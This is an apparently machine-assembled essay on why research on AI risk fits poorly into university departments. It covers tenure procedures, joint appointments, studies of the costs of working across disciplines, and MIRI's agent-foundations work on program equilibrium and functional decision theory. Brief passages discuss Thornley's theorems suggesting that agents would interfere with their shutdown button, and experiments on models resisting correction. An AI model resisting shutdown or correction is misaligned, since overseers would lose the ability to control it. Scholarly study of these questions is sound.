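# Why AI risk research that crosses disciplines fits no university department

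## What a university department does, and the research that does not fit one

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence draws on several academic fields. Studying whether people could lose control of a capable AI system, for example, may require decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty), machine learning, economics, law and philosophy, sometimes all in the same project. Universities hire, teach and promote through departments, and a department usually covers one discipline. Much of the research has developed outside departments, in non-profit organisations, AI companies, and university research centres that depend on grants and usually have no permanent professorships of their own. The department system is an obvious possible reason for this, but there are others, and their effects are hard to separate.

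*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows the difficulty on a small scale. It considers how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Elliott Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper, but he regards the problem as one of engineering more than philosophy. Decision theorists usually study how people behave or how rational agents would behave. Thornley proposes a further branch, "constructive decision theory", to study how we want artificial agents to behave and how to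 build agents that behave that way.

Philosophy looks like the department most likely to give someone a permanent post for such a paper, and the journal's decision also suggests this. Philosophers can check the proofs, and many philosophy departments employ a decision theorist, but they would have to count progress on an engineering problem as philosophy. The engineering problem belongs to computer science, but the paper offers theorems about preferences and no working system. Economists routinely work with axioms about preferences, but would probably ask what the economic question was. Even in philosophy, a permanent post is a much larger commitment than thirty pages in a journal, and different people decide on it.

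### What departments control

A tenure line is a permanent or potentially permanent professorship that belongs to a department's budget. In Harvard Magazine's *Reengineering Arts and Sciences*, Christopher Stubbs, then Harvard's dean of science, called the department the university's main structure for both teaching and research. The magazine describes it as the place where people make decisions about appointments and facilities.

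Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), for example, which includes the philosophy, economics and government departments, defines an assistant professor as someone with the potential to compete for a tenured position "in the department" within seven years. The goal from the start is therefore tenure in one department. According to the Harvard FAS memo on promotion, a committee first reads the candidate's dossier, and then the department's tenured professors meet to decide whether the case deserves further review. If it doesn't, they tell the candidate and the dean in writing. If it does, they ask the dean for permission to collect letters from scholars elsewhere, enclosing a draft of the letter, a list of recipients and a "comparison list" of other scholars. The Harvard Crimson reported a 2022 plan under which a tenure review needs at least ten such letters; departments used to collect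 twelve to fifteen. Under Harvard FAS's *Chapter 4B*, only tenured professors vote on whether a case proceeds, although junior colleagues may write to the dean in confidence.

Departments at Columbia, like those at Harvard, can block a tenure case at the start. A nomination at Columbia needs the votes of at least a majority of the department's eligible tenured professors, according to Columbia University's *Promotion and Tenure Committee (PTC) of the Arts and Sciences*, and a candidate whose post spans two departments needs a favourable vote in each. Departments do not make the final decision at either university. A dean authorises the letters at Harvard, and a committee of about fifteen full professors reviews the departments' nominations at Columbia.

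The outside letters matter most for somebody who works between fields. For one type of post, the professor in residence, Harvard FAS's *Chapter 7C* lists what the request for a letter should contain, which is a broad description of the field, the criteria for the appointment, the comparison list, and a request that the recipient compare the people named. A philosophy department might have to draw up such a list for a philosopher who has proved a shutdown theorem. If it names decision theorists, they will probably rank him by what he has added to decision theory, and the work's bearing on AI, which was his reason for doing it, may count for little. If it names AI safety researchers, many of them will work at companies or non-profits and will have no record that a philosopher could compare with his.

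Teaching has the same effect. In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos* (2021), the sociologist Jerry Jacobs defends the system partly by pointing out that a department has to cover its whole discipline for undergraduates, so its members cannot simply hire the most productive researcher on the market. Enrolments also influence how many posts a department gets. Crooked Timber's *department and punish* (2009) reproduces a blog post by an academic administrator responding to a proposal to replace departments with temporary clusters on topics such as "Body" or "Water". He wrote that he needed someone to teach introductory sociology, and that he had no way of knowing whether a graduate in "Water" could do it, or of persuading an accrediting agency that they could.

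Departments also train their own successors. Harvard Magazine's *Professionalization in the academy* (2009) calls this "the production of the producers" and says that a discipline tries to monopolise both the knowledge in its field and the training of the people who will produce more of it. It gives the example of law, where students cannot take a course outside a law school, except in legal history, so lawyers train all future lawyers. A student who wants to write a doctorate on AI treaties therefore has to choose early which department to train in.

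### Why disciplines last

Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, dates the creation of the department system to between 1870 and 1915, and by 1900 most leading American universities were organized into departments. Scholars' national associations date from the same years. The American Social Science Association, founded in 1865 for amateurs with broad interests, broke up quickly after 1880 into separate bodies for historians, economists and political scientists, among others. People who now study how governments should handle AI are partly trying to recombine the fields that separated in the 1880s.

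In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that the division into departments has lasted because of how academics are hired. On his account, a discipline is both a department within each university and a national labour market, in which sociology departments, for example, hire people with doctorates in sociology. Nearly every university has the same list of departments. A department can admit doctoral students because departments elsewhere will hire them, and those departments can insist on a doctorate in the subject because enough universities produce them. If one university replaced its sociology department, its graduates would hold a degree that no other university was recruiting for, so no university can easily leave the system alone. The undergraduate major also helps keep departments in place, because it gives each one a steady supply of students and therefore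 of posts.

Stephen Turner, whom Jacobs quotes at length, more harshly calls disciplines "cartels that organize markets for the production and employment of students" by shutting out applicants trained elsewhere. He thinks the lack of such a market explains "why interdisciplinary efforts so often fail". But he also sees a benefit in the cartel, because people with the same training can judge one another's work, which is what ten outside letters require.

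Jacobs accepts the core of this argument but is less pessimistic. He argues that a subject has to be broad to win a place on most campuses, and that a broad subject contains rival specialties that compete for students and grants and borrow from neighbouring fields. When economists began to study the family, sociologists and anthropologists had no authority to appeal to. His counts for 2009 show that a subject's size matters a lot and its intellectual standing alone matters little. That year, 812 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in physics, 879 in philosophy and 827 in economics, but only 119 offered one in astronomy, including astrophysics.

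Jacobs's most useful example here is demography, which shows that a field can last a long time without its own department if an existing department will hire its researchers. Demography has scholarly associations and peer-reviewed journals and is widely respected, but when Jacobs wrote, it had no undergraduate degrees, no stand-alone departments and only a handful of doctoral programmes in the United States. Demographers find academic posts mostly in sociology and sometimes in economics, anthropology or public health. Others work at the Census Bureau or the World Health Organization.

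### The research at issue

AI safety is the broad name for research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. We consider four kinds of this work, some of which fit the listed departments better than others.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Most alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models, which places it close to machine learning and so to computer science. It also gets some help from statistics and from philosophers who ask what it means for a system to have an aim. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago.

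Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoning and acting system would be. Its practitioners hope it will inform alignment. A typical problem is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The tools come from decision theory, mathematical logic, probability and game theory, so a single paper may draw on philosophy, economics, mathematics and computer science. Thornley's theorems are closely related to this research.

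Researchers in AI governance study the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. For example, they might ask whether states could verify a treaty that limited the training of very large models. Answering this requires some knowledge of arms control, treaty law and the economics of the chip industry, and enough engineering to say what an inspector could see.

Research on catastrophic risk is even broader. It covers harm to whole societies or to humanity, up to extinction, from sources such as AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Comparing these sources requires biology, history, economics, forecasting and ethics.

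### The departmental explanation and its rivals

The claim to test is that departmental structure kept this work out of universities. According to this claim, no department recognised the research as its own, so the people doing it could not win the first vote on an appointment; students saw no posts at the end and chose other topics or left; and without senior people in permanent posts, nobody could admit the next students or write letters for the next candidate.

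Demography shows that the lack of a department cannot fully explain what happened to AI safety. We also need to know why neighbouring departments declined to adopt it. Jacobs revisits an old disagreement on this point. In 1969, the psychologist Donald Campbell pictured disciplines as tight clusters with empty space between them, because ambitious scholars work on whatever their own field treats as central. Stanley Milgram, in the same volume, saw overlap and potential turf wars, with several disciplines working on any interesting problem. Jacobs thinks the facts favour Milgram, and cites education, which psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists all study. If Milgram is right in general, a topic as large as AI risk should have attracted several disciplines, and their absence for so many years needs some special explanation.

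People also disagree about whether departments are to blame. On Crooked Timber, Michael Bérubé, who had directed a humanities programme, estimated that 96 or 97 out of 100 complaints about disciplines are really about departments. He argued that anyone may read and use another field's ideas, and that the trouble starts with reviews and voting rights. A commenter who signed as SusanC disagreed. In her experience the administration was easy, and the hard part was that economists, anthropologists and computer scientists each make assumptions about human beings that the others find implausible. Changing a university's rules should reduce an administrative obstacle, but if SusanC is right, the obstacle she describes would remain after any reorganisation and would also appear inside research centres.

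Stigma is the most obvious alternative explanation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the wider community worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. On this view, computer scientists knew the work belonged in their departments but did not want it.

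Money also matters, including money for computing power. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Private donors have also funded a good deal of work outside universities. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. It is also Transformer's main funder. Money can also make up for a missing department. Jacobs describes a $370 million complex for translational medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, with room for over 800 investigators, at a time when the field had no departments or doctoral programmes.

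A research centre may fail because its leaders neglected its relations with the host university, or because administrators on either side handled hiring and budgets badly. Poor management of this kind can explain why a particular centre closed, but it does much less to explain why a whole area of research never had tenure lines.

Finally, some researchers may have preferred to work outside universities. People who expected human-level AI within a few years had little patience for a six-year doctorate or a slow journal. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. None of them mentioned being rejected by a department, which is some evidence that they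 were outside by choice. The second reason is weaker evidence of this, because doctoral programmes teach people to write papers for their field.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different outcomes. The most useful comparison is between kinds of work that carried the same stigma but differed in how well they fit a department. An experiment on whether a trained model resists correction and a theorem about why an ideal agent would resist it raise the same worry about losing control, and sceptics would find both equally odd. But only the experiment clearly belongs in computer science. If stigma kept this research out, departments should have rejected both kinds at first and accepted both more readily as the subject became respectable. If poor fit kept it out, departments should have accepted the experiment well before the theorem.

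A shortage of computing power can explain why experimenters left universities for companies, but it does not explain the absence of agent foundations from universities, because proving theorems does not require chips. Low pay could have driven theorists away, but it does so in every subject, and philosophy departments still fill their posts.

Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in academic computer science, with no shortage of students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Tenure votes and comparison lists still work much as they did before, so reputation seems to have been a bigger obstacle than structure for the part of the field that fits computer science. This is much less certain for agent foundations and governance. The researchers' own preferences are the hardest explanation to rule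 out, because universities seldom publish the names of the people they turned down, and someone who never applied because they expected a refusal looks the same from outside as someone who never wanted the job.

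## Joint appointments, cross-listed courses and the cost of working between fields

A university can hire someone whose work crosses two departments through a joint appointment, a single post that the departments share. It can also cross-list a course, offering it under both departments' codes. These are the obvious first things to try for AI risk research because neither requires a new department. Both depend on agreement between departments that have their own budgets and ideas of good work.

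### How a joint appointment works

Some joint appointments don't divide a person's working time between departments. The University of Michigan (2004) defines a joint appointment as any combination of two or more regular appointments, including "dry" ones that carry 0% of the person's effort. A philosopher with a dry appointment in computer science formally belongs to both departments but owes no working time to computer science. Under the university's *Joint Academic Appointments Instructions* for 2026–27, departments need a memorandum of understanding setting out the terms of a post that divides the person's effort, but not for a dry appointment.

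Departments that share a professor have to decide how to divide the professor's time and who pays the salary. Duke University's *Template for Memorandum of Understanding* assumes that a "true" joint appointment splits research, teaching and service time equally, and it has a separate clause for salary. If the salary comes from two divisions, two deans have to agree. Miami University's *Joint Faculty Guide* has the deans set up the search committee together and choose an administrative home, the department that makes sure reviews happen on time.

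Under the University of Oregon's *Joint and Multiple Appointments*, the main department is expected to be the one with the larger share of the post. The University of Virginia wants the departments to choose the main department at the outset, whatever the percentages, and to write the teaching duties into a memorandum that both units and the dean sign on hiring. The teaching clause protects the new recruit, since each chair has introductory courses to staff and might reasonably hope the other department will be flexible.

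The tenure vote is harder to share. Columbia requires a favourable vote in each department, while Duke's template gives the vote to only one department. Duke's review committee asks every relevant unit for its opinion, and committee members from outside the selected department may attend its meeting and speak, but they can't vote. Under either rule, voters need a standard for judging work outside their field, and often there isn't one. Klein (2017) cites a preliminary survey for a 2004 report in which provosts, the chief academic officers of their universities, ranked promotion first among five major impediments to interdisciplinary research. According to a 2015 report, most universities lacked comprehensive and explicit criteria.

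For example, a hypothetical candidate holds a post split equally between philosophy and computer science. In six years she publishes two articles in philosophy journals, two papers at machine learning conferences and two policy papers on AI treaties. Each department credits her only with the two papers in its own field, and the policy papers count for nothing because no political scientist has a vote. A colleague who wrote six philosophy articles gets credit for all six, although she has published as much as he has.

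Suppose also that each department would approve her with a probability of 70%. If both must approve and they decide independently, her chance of tenure is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In practice the two departments would read much of the same evidence and tend to agree, so her chance would be between 49% and 70%. Giving the vote to philosophy alone, as Duke's template would, raises her chance back to 70%, but she then has to succeed as a philosopher, with four of her six papers counting for little. This arrangement is safer because it restores the single-discipline test that the joint post was meant to soften. A memorandum could state that all six papers count, but the philosophers would still have to judge machine learning papers they had no training to read.

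### Sharing a course

Cross-listing a course gives two departments a claim on the same students, which causes difficulty because enrolments bring money and posts, as the previous section described. It still looks easier than a joint appointment, because nobody's career depends on a vote.

Suppose the same invented scholar teaches a course on the control of advanced AI to 40 students, of whom 30 register under the computer science code and 10 under the philosophy code. If each department gets credit for the students registered under its own code, philosophy pays half her salary but gets a quarter of the enrolments. If credit is divided by share of salary, each department gets 20. Miami University uses the second method for people whose posts span two divisions, splitting the net teaching revenue by each division's share of the salary. This is fair to both sides, but it covers only teachers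 with a joint appointment. The rules can be much vaguer when a department lends somebody to teach a class elsewhere. Cal Poly Pomona's *Review of Policy 1305 Joint Teaching Appointments* found that the university's policy had confused such loans with formal joint appointments, and that there was no record of the academic senate adopting the policy.

Prerequisites are the next problem. Computer science may want students to have taken linear algebra and a first course in machine learning, while philosophy may want logic. Very few undergraduates qualify if the course enforces both requirements, but if it enforces neither, the teacher spends the first weeks on basics that half the class already knows. Cognitive science, which draws on psychology, computer science, linguistics and philosophy, has had a related problem. In *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, Stillings (1993) reported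 from a workshop that many of the field's degree programmes relied heavily on courses that departments already taught. The participants concluded that such courses were not the best way to show students how the parts of the field fitted together.

A shared course may also not survive its teacher's departure, because neither department needs it for its own degree and the hiring department will fill the vacancy according to what it considers its most urgent need. Duke University's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Duke Interdisciplinary Priorities Committee* (2021) found that courses across units remained difficult to organise, 53 years after a reform meant to encourage them, because departments often put their own core teaching first. Duke was unusually committed to interdisciplinary work, with eleven university-wide institutes and initiatives at the time. Stillings adds that programmes run between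 departments often have to keep renegotiating teaching and budgets, and that staff may begin to fear for their tenure.

### What working between fields costs

The invented candidate's problem resembles one that researchers have measured in Italy. In 2012, Italian academics seeking eligibility for an associate or full professorship applied for national accreditation in a discipline, and a panel of the discipline's senior academics judged them. Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, analysed 55,497 applications to 174 panels, which approved 43% of them. They measured a candidate's fit with the discipline by the share of the candidate's articles that appeared in journals where its senior members also published. They measured past performance by adding up the journals' impact factors, which roughly indicate how often each journal's articles are cited.

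Candidates with a poor fit did worse at every level of performance. Among those with weak records, the predicted chance of approval was 31% with a good fit and 21% with a poor one, a penalty of about 32%. Among those with strong records, it was 75% and 38%, a penalty of about 49%. If panels marked down misfits only because they doubted their ability, the penalty should have been smaller for candidates with strong records. Fini and colleagues conclude that panels were also protecting the boundaries of their discipline from people capable of changing it. As evidence, they find that the penalty rose more steeply with performance in small disciplines, in disciplines with their own journals, and where panel members had publication records typical of the field. The last result is more convincing because panel members were drawn at random from a pool.

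Part of the gap has a less sinister explanation. The performance measure counts journals from every field, so a strong candidate with a poor fit is mostly strong in another field, and a philosophy panel has good reason to give little weight to excellent work in chemistry. This explains the effect of the panel's make-up less well. The study also covers admission to a national pool, which happens before any university makes an appointment. Still, it gives some reason to think that a philosopher with strong machine learning papers cannot count on them to win over other philosophers.

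Other costs arise before anyone votes. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that worked with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the subjects of the works it cited, using the formula

1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of references in subject i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of subjects i and j, judged by how often other papers cite the two together. The sum runs over every pair of subjects, including each subject paired with itself, for which the similarity is 1. To take invented similarities, a paper that cites machine learning and statistics equally, with a similarity of 0.6, scores 0.2. If it cites machine learning and philosophy equally, with a similarity of 0.1, it scores 0.45. The measure therefore gives more weight to distant combinations, which suits AI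 risk research better than a simple count of fields.

A 10% increase in a scientist's interdisciplinarity score was associated with 7.7% fewer papers over a career and 6.9% more citations. The same scientist also published less in years of more interdisciplinary work, so the drop in output isn't just due to slower people choosing such topics. Leahey and colleagues suggest that output falls because learning a second field takes time and because collaborators from different fields disagree, as do reviewers. One scholar they interviewed, who moved between political philosophy and mathematical work, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain". Most of these difficulties would remain if universities abolished departments.

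For the hypothetical candidate, though, the slower pace matters much less than which papers each department counts. A loss of 7.7% on six papers is about half a paper, and even a loss four times as large would be less than two, but each department leaves out four papers because they are outside its field. The real effect is surely smaller than in this example, because few departments ignore all outside work. It is also unclear how well the 7.7% estimate applies to AI theorists, because the sample was mostly natural scientists and engineers, all attached to centres that supported collaboration.

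The extra citations may also come too late to help with tenure. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* compares matched pairs of researchers and finds that the interdisciplinary ones publish work with less impact in the short run but eventually overtake the specialists in the number and value of their grants. A tenure review after seven years, as at Harvard, may come before then.

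In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) tracked 154,021 researchers who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013, and measured how far their papers from around the time of the dissertation cited work outside their main discipline. They counted a career as over when the person had published nothing for five years. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by year 8, while the moderately interdisciplinary group took more than 20 years to lose half its members. Most exits came early, as people moved into faculty posts and approached tenure.

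This is consistent with departments turning people away, but the study can't confirm it. Berkes and colleagues list departmental structure as one possible factor, alongside grant funding and bias in peer review. Somebody who stops publishing may have failed to get tenure or may have taken a better job. In AI, it would be even harder to tell which, given what companies pay. The most disciplinary quarter of the biomedical researchers also stopped publishing earlier than the moderate group.

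Evidence on grants is mixed. Lindell Bromham, a biologist at the Australian National University, and two colleagues examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian grant scheme over five years. They adapted a measure of biodiversity, treating the fields in a proposal like species in a habitat. A proposal scored higher if its fields were further apart and more evenly balanced. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after the researchers allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. Because the scheme covered every discipline, including the humanities, this study has the broadest relevance to AI governance or agent foundations.

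It is uncertain why cross-discipline research is less likely to be funded. According to the limbic, a medical news site, Bromham's team suggested that reviewers may be ill-equipped to assess every part of a mixed proposal, or that such proposals may on average be weaker by the usual measures. In the Australian National University's *Despite advantages, cross-discipline research has a lower chance of receiving funding* (2016), Bromham said the next step would be to investigate the cause.

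The funder responded by letting applicants mark their proposals as interdisciplinary and by recruiting assessors with experience across fields. The Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary projects* then reported that 18.5% of these proposals succeeded in 2017, against 18.7% of all proposals, and that 59% of the funded projects carried the label. Together these figures imply that about 60% of all applicants had claimed the label and that the remaining proposals succeeded about 19% of the time. Because most applicants chose the label for themselves, we can learn little from it about proposals that combine distant fields, which did badly in Bromham's study. A project that joined moral philosophy to machine learning could still be at a disadvantage without affecting the average much.

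### The case for departments

These findings don't show that departments make bad decisions. A permanent post can last thirty years, so a department that refuses to count papers it cannot assess may be protecting its students and future appointments from a serious mistake. According to Jacobs, broad disciplines also pick up new topics from neighbouring fields.

The biomedical data give this view some support. Research became more interdisciplinary over the decades that Berkes and colleagues studied, mainly because people who began within a discipline broadened their work as they gained experience. Those who began with more interdisciplinary work than most narrowed their focus, especially in the first few years after graduation. Researchers therefore typically established themselves in one field before branching out, which is roughly how one would expect departments to absorb new topics if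 Jacobs is right.

Starting within a discipline and moving to interdisciplinary work later has drawbacks, however. Berkes and colleagues find that later interdisciplinary work helps people avoid poorly cited papers somewhat less if they started within a discipline than if they started between fields. This route also delays work on AI risk. For a student who wants to work on shutdown problems, other work takes up the doctorate and most of the tenure clock. That delay may be tolerable for a demographer, but much less so for someone who expects very capable AI within a few years.

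### Cluster hires and new colleges

Many universities have tried to make room for people whose work falls between departments while keeping the benefits of departments. One way is the cluster hire, in which a university creates several posts around one topic and places them in different departments, often as joint appointments. The recruits then have colleagues who can understand their work, and the university signals to each department that the topic matters.

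Duke University has encouraging figures on a similar approach, in which its university-wide institutes helped pay to recruit people into permanent posts. By 2021, 43 of these recruits had been through at least one tenure or promotion review, including some who arrived with tenure. Duke reports that 13 had won a lecture award chosen by the university's promotion committee, five to six times the usual rate. So people hired across fields can do very well by ordinary academic standards. But the comparison covers only those who reached a review, and the extra money probably helped Duke attract unusually strong candidates.

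A cluster hire changes who proposes a post more than who decides on tenure. William & Mary's draft handbook (2024) requires a department or School to make every tenured or tenure-eligible appointment, although the person may also hold a joint appointment in a programme. Under a rule like this, five people hired together to study AI safety would still face separate tenure votes in the departments that employed them.

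A new college of computing or AI could change more. If it counts as a School and has its own tenure lines, it can appoint and promote people without approval from the philosophy or economics department. If its members keep their tenure in older departments, it is closer to a research centre with a dean. The college's name doesn't show which arrangement it has, so this is the first thing to check when a university announces one.

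Even a college with its own tenure lines has to recruit the first faculty who vote on tenure from existing fields. Schunn, Crowley and Okada, in *Cognitive Science*, surveyed researchers with joint papers at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meetings in 1994 and 1995. Among those who worked in departments of cognitive science, 68% had trained as psychologists and 21% as computer scientists. A college of AI would probably draw even more heavily on one field. Our invented candidate would get full credit there for her two machine learning papers, but computer scientists would still have to decide how to value the other four.

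## Agent foundations between philosophy, economics and computer science

Much of the research in agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In its explanation of a 2016 grant, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) says that MIRI opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly wrote about AI safety for the public. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, and by 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year. Its researchers faced no tenure votes, but like many people in philosophy, economics and computer science departments, they mostly produced theorems and arguments.

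### The research programme

Textbook models of choice usually put the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player sits outside a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, described the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. Somebody could alter its parts, and it may be able to alter them itself. People may also copy it, or run it in advance to see what it will do.

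This last possibility raises problems for decision theory. People never meet exact copies of themselves, but a company can run the same program a thousand times. A rival who has the code can also test how the program will respond to a threat. MIRI wanted a theory of how such an agent should choose. It also worked on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it.

Another large part of the programme was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. An academic reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody knows. A sensible bettor would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory assigns either 0 or 1, because the digit follows from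 the definition of π and the theory allows only for missing information, not for limited computing time.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he expected any general AI to face questions it had no time to settle by deduction. He thought a theory of how to reason about such questions would make it easier to design systems whose thinking people could understand, though MIRI did not expect anyone to build an advanced AI out of formal logic. He doubted that anyone could make an AI safe without that understanding. He looked for obstacles by imagining how to design a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and asking which problems would remain.

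### Two programs that read each other's code

One of the programme's results concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that in a single game between strangers, both defect and get 1.

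Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. A player could submit a program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two such programs cooperate, but an extra space in one of them makes both defect. A player could instead submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move, but two of those would simulate each other forever.

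A third kind of program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It is not obvious what happens when FairBot plays a copy of itself, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, arithmetic can also express claims about them. The notation □S means "arithmetic contains a proof of S". Löb proved that if arithmetic proves □S → S ("if S has a proof, then S is true"), then it also proves S.

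Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Both programs have the same code and read the same code, so they make the same move. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, which here means a proof of C. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true (□C → C), and arithmetic can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, so each player gets 2.

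This can look like a trick, because the proof seems to come from nowhere. The argument behind Löb's theorem shows how to build it:

1. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then C".
2. If L had a proof, arithmetic could prove that fact. It could combine it with L to prove C. So arithmetic proves □L → □C.
3. FairBot's code gives □C → C. Together with step 2, this gives □L → C.
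4. But □L → C is what L says, so arithmetic has now proved L. It can therefore also prove □L, and by step 3 it proves C.

The programs need not be identical. Suppose two programmers each write FairBot in their own style, and let C now be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of C contains the proof each program searches for, that the other cooperates, so □C → C still holds and the rest of the argument still works.

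FairBot is also hard to exploit. If your program defects against it, FairBot cannot find a proof that your program cooperates, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements, so it defects too and you get 1. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, so when both players submit it, neither gains by switching. Its main weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3.

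Research on such games has been published in several fields. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, introduced them as "program equilibrium" in 2004 in *Games and Economic Behavior*, an economics journal. His programs compare their own text with that of the other player's program. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and co-authors, several of them connected with MIRI, circulated a preprint that replaced the comparison with a search for proofs. Their programs search without limit, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch removed the need for unlimited search in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, where he proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

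Also in 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a program in the journal *Theory and Decision* that uses no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two copies don't simulate each other forever, because one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates outright, after about 100 runs on average, and the others copy it. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's averages 1.02, because it gets 3 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, while one that always cooperates gets 2.

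A logician would probably call Critch's theorem the main contribution of this work and the game an application. A game theorist would credit Tennenholtz with showing that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a single game, and see the later papers as making that cooperation more robust. A computer scientist would ask how long the programs take to run, and so might prefer Oesterheld's.

A philosopher might doubt that the result has much bearing on rational choice. Philosophers disagree about whether you should cooperate with someone who thinks exactly as you do when your choice can't influence theirs. In the program game, the code you submit does influence the other program's move, so someone on either side of that debate can accept the whole result. Soares himself calls Löb's theorem a strange tool for game theory.

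Researchers could therefore publish parts of this work by writing them up as contributions to a single field. But MIRI did the research for what it could add to AI safety, and nobody in these fields had to judge that. Someone who had written one paper for each field would have the same trouble as the candidate in the previous section, whose two departments each counted a third of her work.

### Newcomb's problem and a new decision theory

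MIRI's best-known proposal in philosophy starts from Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969. A predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

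Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If you take only the opaque box, it is probably full, and you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you take both boxes, the opaque one is probably empty, and you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. So under this theory, you should take only the opaque box.

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter, and your choice can't change what is in the box now. If the probability that the box is full is p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of p, so the theory implies that you should take both.

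Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what output of its decision procedure would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on how you reason, so if your procedure's output is "one box", the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled that box. Functional decision theory therefore gives the same answer as evidential theory here, but the two differ when the choice and the outcome merely share a cause. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for tobacco. Under evidential theory, it seems you should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. Under functional decision theory, you may smoke, because whether you have the gene does not depend on your decision procedure. Soares wrote that MIRI had been looking for one simple principle that does better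 than causal theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential theory in the smoking problem.

Functional decision theory's advice about blackmail is harder to accept. Suppose exposure would cost a victim $1,000,000 and a blackmailer demands $100,000. He judges people well enough to approach 99% of those who would pay but only 1% of those who would refuse. On average, people who would pay lose $99,000 and people who would refuse lose $10,000, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. But someone who has already received the demand must either pay $100,000 or lose $1,000,000, so causal decision theory recommends paying.

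### The referee's account

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published much of his referee report on a paper that Yudkowsky and Soares had submitted to a philosophy journal. Referees rarely do this, but he said he was making an exception because the two were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it.

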